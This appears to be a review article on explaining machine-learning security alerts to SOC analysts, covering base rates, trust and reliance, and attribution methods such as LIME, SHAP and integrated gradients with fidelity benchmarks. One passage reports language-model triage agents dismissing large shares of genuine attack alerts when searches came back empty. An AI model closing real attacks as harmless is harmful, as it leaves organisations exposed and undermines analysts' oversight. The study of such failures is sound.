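# Explainability and analyst trust in machine-learning security alerts

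## What a security alert is and what it means to explain one

A security alert is a notice from a detection system that a file, event or user may be malicious. Alerts come from antivirus programs, network sensors, and monitoring software on laptops and servers. In many organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) handles them. Some detection systems apply rules written by people, and anyone with the right background can read a rule and see why it fired. Others use a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past examples to separate malicious items from benign ones. Specialists call a large model of this kind a black box because people can't read it the way they read a rule. Its alerts give the analyst a verdict, often with a score, and little else. Explainability research tries to supply the missing reasons. Whether those reasons match what the model relied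 on is a separate question from whether they help analysts make better decisions.

### From detector to decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a laptop in an accounts department starts PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, at two in the morning and runs a script that contacts a server no other machine in the company has contacted. Software on the laptop records the event and passes it to a detector. The detector turns the record into features, which are measurable properties such as the hour, the length of the command and the age of the server's domain name. The model maps those features to a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. No person has seen the event yet. It becomes an alert only because the score exceeds a threshold of 0.90, which somebody at the vendor or in the SOC chose. A lower threshold would catch more attacks and raise more false alarms.

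Another program may filter the alert before it reaches anyone. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 works, describes filters that learn to suppress alerts that are very likely benign. Designers set these filters cautiously because a suppressed attack can cost the organisation far more than an analyst's time. According to the survey, production systems are usually allowed to suppress less than 2% of malicious alerts.

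If the alert survives, a tier-1 analyst, typically a junior one, triages it. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, identify four kinds of information that analysts check: whether the alert falls within what the SOC is supposed to watch, what other alerts fired around it, how the affected machine has been behaving, and whether there is evidence that an attack happened or succeeded. For the laptop, the analyst might ask whether the IT department runs a maintenance script at night and look up what the script fetched. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it. Closing it matters because a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

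An escalated alert goes to more experienced analysts in tiers 2 and 3, who investigate it in depth. If they confirm an incident, more people become involved. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, lists incident handlers, the owners of the affected systems, lawyers, human resources staff (if an employee is under suspicion) and the leaders who may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service. A manager deciding whether to take the payroll system offline has little use for knowing how much weight a model gave to the time of night.

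Programs increasingly do the triage too. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on language-model agents for this work, describes a system that imitates analysts' past actions, closes benign alerts by itself and escalates critical ones. Tsegai and colleagues tested five ways of organising a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, and all five dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, as if the lack of results showed that the alerts were harmless. The researchers' own design, in which a separate agent can challenge each proposed decision, dismissed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. These rates may not carry over to other networks, because the alerts came from one recorded attack scenario and two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. When a program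 closes an alert, there may be no person to read an explanation.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a detector examines one million events a day and 100 of them are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones, which sounds like an excellent detector. It yields 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of alerts are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

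P(malicious | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

The base rate, here one malicious event in 10,000, does the damage. Catching the last attack hardly helps, whereas cutting the false-positive rate helps a great deal:

| Malicious events detected | Benign events flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
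| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

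Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre. The nine-person team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts came from attacks that succeeded, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the detector correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity had a legitimate reason. The share of "real" alerts is therefore either about 0.01% or more than a quarter, depending on whether failed attacks count. Other teams will see different proportions, because this centre has an unusually open network and the data leave out alerts from individual machines.

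Benign triggers matter particularly for explanation. If the accounts laptop was running a genuine maintenance script, the detector may have been right that the script was unusual. An accurate explanation of the detector's score would then still not tell the analyst whether to worry.

### What an explanation can be about

An analyst looking at the laptop alert might ask why the model gave it a score of 0.93, what happened on the laptop, whether "malicious" is the right verdict, or what to do next. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, the score might be high mainly because nearly all the night-time scripts in the training data were malware. That would be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label but has nothing to do with malicious behaviour. An explanation that revealed the shortcut would describe the model accurately, but the script might still be malicious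 for reasons that played no part in the score.

An alert can fail to identify the event that led to it, as in one attack that Yang and colleagues traced. In November 2021 an attacker entered a server through a misconfigured database and within two minutes downloaded three files, at least one of them malicious. The compromised server then scanned outside machines and made 1,069 login attempts on websites. The monitoring system raised about 1,100 alerts, nearly all for the login attempts and the rest for scans, password guessing and invalid certificates. None was for the download. The alerts came from written rules, so analysts could see why each had fired without a special method, but they still had to investigate to find the malicious file.

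People can also reach the right verdict but give the wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own network and asked for a verdict and a written justification. The analysts judged correctly in 83% of answers, but only 39% of the justifications gave the actual root cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with better justifications. With 12 people and six cases, the percentages are rough, though the gap is wide. In one case, the company's own scheduled vulnerability scan had triggered the alarm. The case was trivial for anyone who knew the scanning server's role, which was recorded in the asset database. A faithful explanation of a detector's score would include that role only if the detector had it as an input.

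Analysts can get help deciding what to do next without involving the model. Kersten and colleagues gave some of ten tier-1 analysts a four-stage procedure for gathering evidence. The procedure didn't explain any scores, but the analysts who had it were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment than those who didn't.

Explanations take several forms, which the laptop alert can illustrate:

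- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution, for example +0.30 for the unfamiliar server and +0.05 for the hour.
- Similar past cases show the analyst earlier events that resemble this one, along with how they turned out.
- A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the verdict, such as "with a server the company already uses, the score would have been 0.40".
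- A rule states conditions under which the model flags an event, often taken from a surrogate model, a simple model that somebody has fitted to imitate the complex one.
- A confidence score expresses how sure the system is, though 0.93 need not mean that 93% of such alerts turn out to be malicious.
- Written text, nowadays usually from a language model, describes the alert in sentences and can mix the model's reasons, the events on the machine and advice in a single paragraph.

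Any of these may be local or global. A local explanation concerns one verdict, here the laptop's 0.93. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all its inputs, and is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to deploy the detector than to the tier-1 analyst. In *SoK*, a systematic review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) warn against treating these two readers as one. They also identify a third reader, the attacker, who can study explanations to learn how to avoid detection.

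The other main division is between post-hoc and built-in explanations. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after the model gives its verdict, so the explanation can be wrong about the model. Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how well the explanation matches what the model relied on. A built-in explanation is the model itself, which must be simple enough to follow, such as a short decision tree. But Nadeem and colleagues doubt that showing an analyst the paths through about a hundred trees makes the model any easier to understand.

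### Trust and reliance

Much of the literature claims that explanations will increase trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which in a SOC means escalating what the model flags or leaving alone what it clears. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still distinguishes being willing to be vulnerable from acting on advice.

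Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, as Lee and See note. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives for relying on a system, so an analyst with forty alerts left at the end of a shift may accept the verdicts of a tool they don't much trust.

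Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance requires avoiding both, so Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust scores cannot measure it. Trust can rise whether decisions improve or get worse. To tell which happened, a researcher has to check, case by case, whether people followed the advice and whether it was correct.

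Every alert in the queue is a verdict of "malicious", or at least "suspicious", so over-reliance on alerts wastes investigations, and under-reliance lets attacks through. In the worked example, an analyst who closed all 1,099 alerts unread would be right about 91% of them and would miss every attack that the detector had found. Axelsson expected that security officers who faced a stream of false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. He inferred this from studies of power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run the experiment on intrusion detection.

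Over-reliance becomes the more dangerous error once a system also recommends closing alerts. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which in practice means accepting the output without checking it enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that the related problem of complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do on a tier-1 shift.

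### Kinds of evidence

The mathematics of an explanation method establishes what its output means and under which assumptions. Laboratory tests can check fidelity on thousands of files or connections, for instance by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the model's score falls. These tests don't involve analysts, so they cannot show whether an explanation helps them. Attack experiments show what an adversary with a given level of access could do to an explanation, or learn from it, but not how often real attackers try.

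Evidence from people is scarcer. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the literature they reviewed, with a median of eight participants. Interviews reveal needs and irritations that laboratory tests would not, but Moosmann and colleagues point out that they record analysts' perceptions and don't test their ability. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation on a decision, but they are less realistic. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Most also had participants decide in several steps, whereas a SOC analyst usually receives an alert with the verdict already attached.

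Studies that observe working teams capture the real workload and stakes, but they rarely have a comparison group, and unless someone reopens the closed alerts, the number that were attacks remains unknown. Ndichu and colleagues class only a small part of their 87 core studies as evidence from production or the field. Legal texts are a different sort of evidence. They establish who is owed an explanation and what it must contain, whether or not any existing method can provide it.

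## How the main explanation methods work

Most explanations of security alerts are feature attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six attribution methods share one form. Each gives a number to every feature that is present, and these numbers plus a starting value add up to roughly the model's score. Some methods get the numbers only by sending inputs to the detector and recording its scores, which an outside auditor can do. Others need the detector's internal parameters, which a vendor may not share.

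A detector might check office documents for two features: a macro (a small program inside the document) that runs when somebody opens the document, and a shell call (an instruction that starts another program). A document with both scores 0.9. It would score 0.3 with only the macro, 0.2 with only the shell call and 0.1 with neither. Together, the features raise the score by much more than the sum of their separate effects, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.9 is due to the macro.

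### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It assumes that even a complicated model behaves almost like a straight line close to any one input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of its features removed.
2. Run every copy through the detector and record the score.
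3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the features each copy has kept, minimising the weighted squared error and using only a handful of features.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. The document has only four possible versions, so no sampling is necessary. If each removed feature halves a version's weight, the fit comes out like this:

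| Version of the document | Detector's score | Weight | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro and shell call | 0.9 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Macro only | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.41 |
| Shell call only | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 1/4 | −0.12 |

LIME would give the macro a weight of 0.53 and the shell call 0.43. The ranking is sensible, but the linear model misses all four scores and gives the empty document a negative one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses two repairs. One is to fit the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit, but the coefficients then describe something further removed from the detector's decision. The other is to force the simple model's output to stay between 0 and 1, but the coefficients then no longer add up in a simple way. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model curves sharply even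 near the input. They suggested measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

Removing features at random causes more problems in security data than in text, where a sentence missing one word is still close to a normal sentence. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of network packets. TCP and UDP are alternative protocols, and a TCP flag is meaningful only in a TCP packet, but random removal can delete the protocol and leave the flag. The detector then scores a packet that could not exist. That score has no basis in the detector's training, but LIME still uses it to fit its linear model.

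LIME also removes only features that are present. If a program looks suspicious because it lacks a digital signature, the explanation cannot include the missing signature unless somebody has made "unsigned" a feature. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same alert can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

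### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the score is the payout. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

If the macro comes first, it raises the document's score from 0.1 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.2, and the shell call then adds 0.6. If the shell call comes first, it adds 0.1 and the macro then adds 0.7. The macro's average is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 and the shell call's is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, for n features:

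φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S is a group of features, |S| is its size and f(S) is the score when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before feature i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three of these properties: the contributions sum exactly to the score, absent features get zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the score in every combination of features.

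Even with these guarantees, Shapley values don't show an analyst how much of a feature's contribution depends on another feature. The macro and the shell call together add 0.5 beyond the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley value splits that bonus equally. A different detector that scored the macro alone at 0.55 and the shell call alone at 0.45 would produce the same Shapley values, 0.45 and 0.35. If both detectors raise an alert above 0.5, deleting the shell call would clear the document in the original detector but not in the other.

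The formula also requires f(S), but most detectors cannot score an input with missing features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP, their version for machine learning, by averaging the detector's score over inputs that match the original on the features in S. This average is hard to calculate, so they suggest assuming that features are independent and filling in the missing values from other records, whether or not those values are consistent with the features in S. A record can then keep its TCP flag but get UDP as its protocol from another record. A further simplification assumes that the model is linear and fills in the missing values with averages. If 30% of documents have macros, the detector then has to score a document with a value of 0.3 for a feature that should be either 0 or 1.

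Exact calculation is impractical for most detectors because the number of groups of features doubles with each added feature. A PDF detector with 135 features has more than 10⁴⁰ groups. Kernel SHAP, the common approximation, alters the input, queries the detector and fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights the altered versions differently. It gives infinite weight to the version with every feature and the version with none, which forces the linear model to match the detector's scores for both. In the document example, the fit then returns exactly 0.45 and 0.35.

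Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) report in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* that LIME and SHAP have particular difficulty with benign files. A few features can make an Android app malicious, but many make it benign, so removing features at random from a benign app almost never produces a copy that the detector flags. If every copy gets the same verdict, the regression has no differences to fit and can give every feature a weight of zero. An analyst who wants to know why the detector cleared an app would then get an empty explanation.

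### Integrated gradients

A developer with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one feature increases slightly. A large gradient can suggest that a feature is important, but an important feature can have a gradient of zero if the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the score is 1.

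Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, which usually comes within 5% of the correct total. A developer can check the sum against the difference between the two scores. The calculation assumes that the points between the baseline and the input are meaningful inputs, which is more reasonable for photographs, which can be darkened gradually, than for documents, which can't contain half a macro.

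Integrated gradients can give an analyst different explanations for two detectors that score every possible document the same. Suppose the document detector calculates its score as 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.1s + 0.5ms, where m and s are 1 if the macro and shell call are present and 0 if not. With the empty document as baseline, integrated gradients give 0.45 for the macro and 0.35 for the shell call, the same as the Shapley values. If the last term is changed to 0.5m²s, every possible document keeps its score, because the square of 1 is 1 and the square of 0 is 0. But the contributions change to 0.53 for the macro and 0.27 for the shell call. The two detectors differ only for values of m other than 0 and 1, which no document can have.

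Integrated gradients also require a score that changes smoothly. The score of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the method has no useful gradients to add up.

The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line was the only path that always treated interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of methods. Axioms still leave room for judgement. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give the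 first input all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

### The choice of baseline

None of these axioms determines which baseline to use. The usual choice for photographs is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and that the model scores near zero. They concede that their choice for text, a vector of zeros, does not correspond to any valid input.

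Security data have no obvious baseline equivalent to a black image. For detectors that read a program's raw bytes, *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) mentions an empty file and a file filled with zero bytes as candidates. The choice affects the explanation because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any feature equal to its baseline gets no credit. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this effect in eye scans, where a black baseline gives a dark lesion no importance. Similarly, a baseline of zero bytes would give no credit to a run of zeros inside a malicious program, even if the detector relied on it. Choosing a baseline for a network connection is even harder, because a connection with zero duration, zero bytes and port 0 would look very odd rather than neutral, and a detector might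 well flag it.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) notes that a "neutral" baseline can mean one that is uninformative to people, to the data or to the model. It proposes a baseline of the last kind, derived from the trained model. A model can also be trained to treat a chosen baseline as neutral, as *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) did with an empty molecule. In each batch of 99 training examples, 33 were real, 33 were empty molecules labelled "positive" and 33 were empty molecules labelled "negative", so the model learned to score the empty molecule 0.5. A malware-detection vendor could do the same with an empty file, but this requires changing the detector, which an auditor could not do.

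The baseline problem also affects LIME and SHAP, which have to replace a removed feature with something. It may be better to think of the baseline as part of the question. Suppose every invoice template in a company contains a macro, so that an ordinary invoice scores 0.3. Compared with that invoice, the suspicious document's extra 0.6 comes entirely from the shell call, and the macro contributes nothing. The macro was the larger contributor when the comparison was with an empty document. Both answers are correct, but the analyst probably wanted the comparison with an ordinary invoice.

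### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed working backwards through a neural network instead. The score starts as the "relevance" of the final unit. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

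Here zᵢⱼ is the signal from unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the total that unit j received. If a unit has relevance 0.9 and received +3 from one input and −1 from another, the total is 2 and the inputs' shares of the relevance are 1.35 and −0.45, which sum to 0.9. The process repeats layer by layer until it reaches the input features.

The rule becomes unstable when signals nearly cancel. With +3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and the shares jump to 27 and −26.1. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε to the total, which loses some relevance at each step. They also offer a rule that handles positive and negative signals separately. Both rules count as relevance propagation, because the method is a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. An explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of rule.

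Relevance propagation's explanations also depend on how the network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that gave the same output for every input and found that relevance propagation produced different explanations for them. Retraining a detector could therefore change its explanations even if every verdict stayed the same.

Bach and colleagues note that their method needs no second input for comparison. Lundberg and Lee describe it as equivalent to a method whose reference values are all zero, which suggests that it does not avoid the baseline problem. In detectors that represent an Android app as a long list of 0s and 1s, for example, a feature with the value 0 sends no signal and receives no relevance. A permission that the app does not request can therefore never be part of the explanation, even if its absence changed the score.

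### LEMNA and xNIDS

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA* for security data after concluding that LIME's assumptions of independent features and a straight local boundary often fail there. One of their test cases was a neural network that finds where each function begins in a program's bytes. In the sequence 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, the function begins at 83, and the most important clue is the run of 90s before it, which a method that treats each byte separately can miss.

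LEMNA keeps LIME's random removal of features but changes the model that it fits to the scores. A constraint called fused lasso limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ:

Σⱼ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

Neighbouring features then tend to appear in the explanation together. In a product review, the explanation could be "not worth the price", whereas a method without the constraint might pick out only "not". To handle curved boundaries, LEMNA replaces the single linear model with a mixture of K linear models. An algorithm alternates between assigning the altered copies to these models and refitting each model to its copies. The explanation comes from the linear model that best matches the detector near the original input.

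The limit S strongly affects LEMNA's explanations. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for program bytes and to 10,000 for PDF files, whose features are fairly independent. At 10,000, the constraint has little effect. At 0.0001, the formula, taken literally, prevents any two coefficients from differing by more than 0.0001, so the ranking of the bytes depends on tiny differences. LEMNA also assumes that neighbouring features matter to a similar degree. That is plausible for consecutive bytes, but the order of columns in a table of network features may be arbitrary. For example, the TCP and UDP columns are often adjacent, although a packet that uses one doesn't use the other.

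Wei and colleagues built xNIDS for network detectors that also take earlier traffic into account. A port scan, for example, consists of many connections that look harmless individually, so explaining only the latest packet would not show why the detector raised an alert. xNIDS first looks for the past traffic that affected the detector's score. It gives the detector a short stretch of history and compares the new score with the original. If the difference is 0.01 or more, it doubles the stretch; otherwise it halves it, up to a set number of attempts. It then removes individual hosts and protocols from the history and checks that the score stays about the same.

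Next, xNIDS creates altered copies of the remaining traffic, with more weight on recent packets, and fits a linear model to the detector's scores. The fit uses sparse group lasso, which selects or discards whole groups of related features, such as those that describe TCP, and then picks features within the chosen groups. Ideally, the detector's designers define the groups. Otherwise, xNIDS derives them from correlations in the data or, if there are no data, treats each feature as its own group. The groups affect only the regression, so the altered copies can still include impossible packets. xNIDS also requires a stored copy of the relevant past traffic.

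*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework meant to give the reasons for an alert in a way that fits what analysts already know about attacks. Detectors that learn only from normal traffic need different explanation methods.

### Counterfactuals, nearest examples and surrogate trees

A program finds a counterfactual by searching for the closest input that gets the opposite verdict. With an alert threshold of 0.5, deleting either the shell call or the macro would clear the suspicious document. The two changes are equally small, so an analyst who sees only one may think the other feature doesn't matter.

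The search needs a sensible measure of "closest", and numerical distance isn't one for network ports. Ports 443 and 444 are adjacent but serve different purposes, while 80 and 443 both carry web traffic. Files pose a further problem because their features depend on one another. Deleting a section from a program changes its size and may stop it from running, so a list of altered feature values may not describe any working file.

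Similar past cases have the advantage of being real. Nadeem and colleagues also list methods that pick out a few typical cases. Both kinds of method assume that the similarity measure reflects what the detector relied on. A malicious program and a harmless one can look alike merely because the same tool compressed them. Past cases can also be mislabeled, and the explanation then uses that error to justify the current verdict.

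To build a surrogate decision tree, a developer runs many inputs through the detector and trains a small tree to predict its outputs. A tree can represent combinations of features that a sum of contributions cannot. A tree that checks for the macro and then the shell call reproduces all four document scores exactly. But a detector with thousands of features may need a tree too large to read, and a smaller tree would leave out some of the detector's behavior.

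Such a tree is easy to overrate when attacks are rare. The detector in the earlier base-rate example flagged about 1,100 of a million events, so a tree that called every event benign would agree with it 99.9% of the time but explain none of its alerts. Developers therefore need to check agreement on the flagged events separately. A model that reproduces a detector's answers may also rely on different features. When Warnecke and colleagues trained neural networks to copy two detectors, the ten most important features in the copy and the original overlapped by only about 70% for Android apps and 55% for PDF files.

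## Laboratory tests of explanations on malware and intrusion classifiers

A security team can often check a detector's verdict later by reverse engineering the suspicious file, but it can't check an explanation that way because nobody has a list of the features a neural network relied on. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly.

### How to measure fidelity

The most common test removes the top-ranked features. Warnecke and colleagues call its result descriptive accuracy:

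DAₖ(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0)_c

Here x is the item the detector f examined, x₁ to xₖ are the k features the explanation ranks highest, and c is the original verdict. The result is the detector's score for that verdict after the researcher sets those features to zero. If they are the right features, the score falls quickly, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

Suppose the document with a macro and a shell call has a third feature, the number of fonts, which the detector ignores. Three explanations might rank the features differently:

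| Ranking | Original score | One feature removed | Two removed | Three removed | Average height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, shell call, fonts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Shell call, macro, fonts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Fonts, macro, shell call | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The test penalises the explanation that put the fonts first. But it uses only the order of the features, so an explanation that gave the macro 99% of the credit would score the same as one that gave it 56%.

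Guo and colleagues used two more tests for LEMNA. They inserted the top-ranked features into a sample with the opposite verdict to see whether the verdict changed, and they built samples that kept only those features and randomized the rest. These tests show whether the features are enough to produce the verdict, whereas removal shows whether the verdict depends on them. Removing the macro from the document cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.2, but inserting the macro into an empty document raises the score only from 0.1 to 0.3, so an explanation that named only the macro would do well on removal and badly on insertion.

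Other researchers also check the size of the attributions. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) replace features with baseline values and calculate the correlation between the attributions and the resulting changes in score. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the attributions do not track the changes at all.

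An explanation can have high fidelity and still be useless to an analyst, for example because it lists 2,000 features. Warnecke and colleagues therefore propose five more criteria:

- Sparsity means that only a few features get much weight. The researchers scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and measure what share of them falls within a distance r of zero. The faster this share rises with r, the sparser the explanation.
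- Completeness means that the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input.
- Stability means that repeated runs on the same input produce the same top features. If two runs share four of their top ten, the score is 4/10 = 0.4.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot alter an input so that the explanation no longer matches the verdict. Kalakoti and colleagues use the word for a milder requirement, that similar inputs get similar explanations.
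- Efficiency means that the explanation arrives soon enough not to hold up an analyst's work.

### Six methods on four detectors

Before Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, security researchers had examined only one explanation method, LEMNA. The team rebuilt four published neural networks. Drebin+ detects Android malware from properties such as an app's permissions and program calls, using data from 129,013 apps. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, using 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files. DAMD reads the raw instructions of Android apps, here 2,123 of them. VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in source code, using 39,757 short pieces of code. The rebuilt networks correctly classified between 91% and 99% of the test items.

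The four middle columns below give the average height of the removal curve, so lower is better. Stability and time are averages over the four systems.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
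| Plain gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

Integrated gradients and relevance propagation, which use the network's internals, did best overall. Their lead was largest on DAMD, where a single app can have 520,000 instructions. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP barely affected the score there. Across repeated runs of the same explanation, LIME's lists of 50 top instructions shared only about two on average, and SHAP's shared fewer than one. The methods also differed greatly in sparsity. For one malicious app, relevance propagation gave substantial weight to 14 instructions and LEMNA to 2,048.

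LIME and similar methods had particular trouble with benign apps. Even when the researchers required only 5% of an app's altered copies to receive the opposite verdict, just 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ met the requirement. The researchers rated all six explanation methods as weak on robustness because of attacks that others had published, and ran no attacks on the methods themselves.

The removal test may slightly favour integrated gradients, because it removes most features by setting them to zero and integrated gradients often start from a baseline of zeros. This cannot explain the whole gap, because LIME and SHAP also set features to zero. A more serious limit is that the networks had only four to six layers, so the figures may not apply to larger detectors.

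### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

Bhusal and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on three tasks: finding abnormal sequences in 11.2 million log entries from a computing cluster, detecting malicious PDF files with the same 135 features as Mimicus+, and detecting images subtly altered to fool a classifier.

Kalakoti and colleagues used real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia to train a neural network to separate important groups of alerts from irrelevant ones. The network classified 3,985 of 4,000 test groups correctly. They then compared four explanation methods on 2,000 groups. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity in the network with its activity on a reference input.

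| Method | Warnecke and colleagues: removal curve (lower is better) | Bhusal and colleagues: correlation (higher is better) | Kalakoti and colleagues: correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.777 | 0.176 |
| DeepLIFT | – | 0.667 | 0.756 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.217 | 0.421 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.171 | 0.396 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.105 | – |

LIME outperformed SHAP in all three comparisons, though only slightly in the two more recent ones. The comparisons also used different versions of SHAP, and the Estonian researchers chose one that draws on the network's internals. Integrated gradients ranked first in the two earlier comparisons but last on the Estonian alerts, which could be due to the different network, data or baseline.

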